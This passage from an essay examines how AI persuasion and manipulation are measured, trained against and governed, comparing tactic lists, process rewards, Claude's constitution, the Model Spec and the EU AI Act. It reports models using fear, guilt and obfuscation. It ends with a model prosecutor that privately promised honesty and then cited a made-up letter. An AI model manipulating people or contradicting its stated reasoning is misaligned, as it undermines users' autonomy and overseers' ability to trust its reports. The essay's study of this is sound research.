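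The manipulative instructions did make some difference in the other two areas, strengthening more people's existing views about the investments and reversing more people's preferences between supplements. But Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether the tactics caused these changes.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other people or cast doubt on their sources of information. These correlations are exploratory and were not corrected for the number of comparisons. The model may also have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting.

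This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that manipulative tactics didn't predict how far people's beliefs moved. It is a problem for anyone who wants to count tactics as an easy measure of outcomes. It is less of a problem for the process criterion, and Akbulut and colleagues themselves regard a manipulative attempt as a harm to the person even when it fails.

The two lists also classify some tactics differently. Akbulut and colleagues count appeals to fear and guilt as manipulative, while Wei and colleagues count them as acceptable. Neither is right in every case, because whether it is acceptable to frighten a smoker depends on whether the fear fits the danger. Someone has to know the facts as well as the tactic to label such an appeal correctly.

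With simulated people, tactics predict effects much better. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on 15 tactics in 1,000 scenarios, with a version of GPT-4o playing the user. The higher a model's total score in a type of scenario, the less its simulated users resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlation may be this strong partly because Yue and colleagues used averages over 200 conversations, which removes much of the variation between individual conversations. Simulated users may also give way to obvious pressure more predictably than people do, in which case a rule tuned on them could penalise the wrong tactics.

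### Process rewards that measure success

Some research on persuasion uses "process reward" to mean something unrelated to the process criterion. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a model to persuade a simulated listener. After every turn, they privately asked the listener whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener was now more open to the proposal. The average answer, *B*, runs from −1 to +1, and the reward for turn *t* is (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁)/2.

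If *B* rises from −0.4 to 0 on the first turn and to 0.6 on the second, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to half the total rise. The turn-by-turn rewards always add up this way, so together they measure how far the listener moved, and the "process" part only identifies which turns helped. With this feedback, the listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without it.

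The question about worries might encourage a persuader to listen, which could make its persuasion more legitimate as well as more effective. But a flatterer could also score well on all three questions, and the researchers didn't ask the listener whether it felt pressured.

### Written rules

A written rule can describe legitimate persuasion in general terms instead of listing tactics. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which includes rules about honesty and manipulation. OpenAI (2025) published a version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2025. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a law that applies to the companies themselves. The table compares some provisions from all three.

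| Provision | What it covers | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution, on manipulation | Influence by "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency" | Process |
| Claude's constitution, on emotion | Appeals to emotion, which are allowed if "accurate and relevant" | Process |
| Claude's constitution, on deception | False beliefs that people "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening" | Process, tested by the person's informed approval |
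| Claude's constitution, on autonomy | Promoting Claude's own views, because of the effect on society as well as on the user | Process and outcome |
| Model Spec (2025), on its aims | Preventing "serious harm to users or others" | Outcome |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm" | Process and outcome together |

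None of these provisions relies on the channel criterion. Even the ban on subliminal techniques is about whether people are aware of an influence, not which channel it comes through.

The constitution's definition of manipulation is partly circular, because a labeller has to know which means are illegitimate before applying it. The examples around it help more. Anthropic tells Claude not to create false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis", which would cover both the friend who lists plane crashes and the one-sided reply to Nadia. But Anthropic also lets Claude choose what to emphasise out of kindness. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were at the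 time. To tell this apart from misleading emphasis, a labeller has to consider what the person ends up believing, not just which facts the reply includes.

These honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. If Nadia's brother asked Claude to write a message that would make her feel too guilty to keep her job, Claude would have to apply Anthropic's rules on avoiding harm to decide whether to help. So under the constitution, Claude's own persuasion is judged mainly by its process, and its help to other persuaders mainly by its outcome.

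The 2025 Model Spec also commits OpenAI not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and harm minimisation, according to its announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Honesty and human agency fit the process criterion best, and harm minimisation fits the outcome criterion. A labeller would need much more detail to apply any of these values to a conversation.

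Article 5 requires both a bad technique and a bad result. Under a June 2023 draft quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, the technique has to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The false "no" about the father's letters is deceptive, but if its only effect is that the woman cares less about her dead father, it may not be harmful enough for the law to apply. Anthropic's rule against lying would forbid it even if it did no harm.

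A harm threshold is reasonable in a law because it keeps regulators out of trivial cases, but it is much less useful in training. Akbulut and colleagues point out that developers can observe how a model behaves before they release it, but can't ethically cause people significant harm in an experiment to test whether the threshold is met. A developer who wants to comply with the law may therefore have to train against the techniques themselves, and treat harm as a reason to worry more about some of them.

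The law also needs definitions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes that a decision is informed if the person understands it, has accurate information, isn't being manipulated and understands the AI's influence. This definition is circular when combined with the draft Act, which prohibits manipulative techniques that impair informed decisions. The proposal's broader definition of "subliminal" is more useful for addressing value change, because it would include influence that people can see if they are likely to remain unaware of how it affects the formation of their values.

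In its announcement *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic grants that specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test. But it prefers broad principles for most purposes, because people can't anticipate every situation and a model may apply a narrow rule badly. Wei and colleagues' list is specific, so anyone can check a transcript for false promises, but the list won't include a new way of bypassing someone's reasoning.

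### Whether written rules change behaviour

Instructions in a prompt can change how a model persuades, as Costello and colleagues found when they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity, completeness and the user's autonomy first, its scores on a ten-point scale fell by 1.03 points for emotional blackmail and 1.41 for encouraging dependency, and its simulated users resisted more. But its scores for some subtler tactics, including obfuscation, rose. Yue and colleagues think this may only reflect more cautious wording. If it doesn't, the instructions partly replaced obvious manipulation with manipulation that is harder to spot.

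The same instructions barely changed how much users resisted GPT-5.4, and instructions that pressured the model to steer users barely changed it either. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model's training had already made it less manipulative, so prompts had less effect either way.

There is also some evidence that training on written values can change a model's choices. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections to about a tenth of the documents used to pretrain small models. Another model had written the reflections in the first person, following a written constitution. Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining followed the constitution better and chose risky options less often in moral dilemmas they hadn't seen before. Adding the reflections only near the end of pretraining had little effect on either result.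 However, these tests had the models choose between fixed answers, which is much easier than advising Nadia over several weeks without slanting the facts.

Developers can also test finished models against their own rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. These tests can show where a model breaks the rules. To find out whether the text of the Model Spec affected the model's behavior, OpenAI would have to compare the model with one trained in the same way without that text.

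A model can also repeat a rule and then break it. One of Wei and colleagues' model prosecutors, arguing an Old Bailey case about an assault in 1849, had the full list of forbidden strategies in its prompt. Its private reasoning included a promise to make no false claims and not to misstate the burden of proof. Its argument to the juror then cited a made-up threatening letter dated 1 November 1849.
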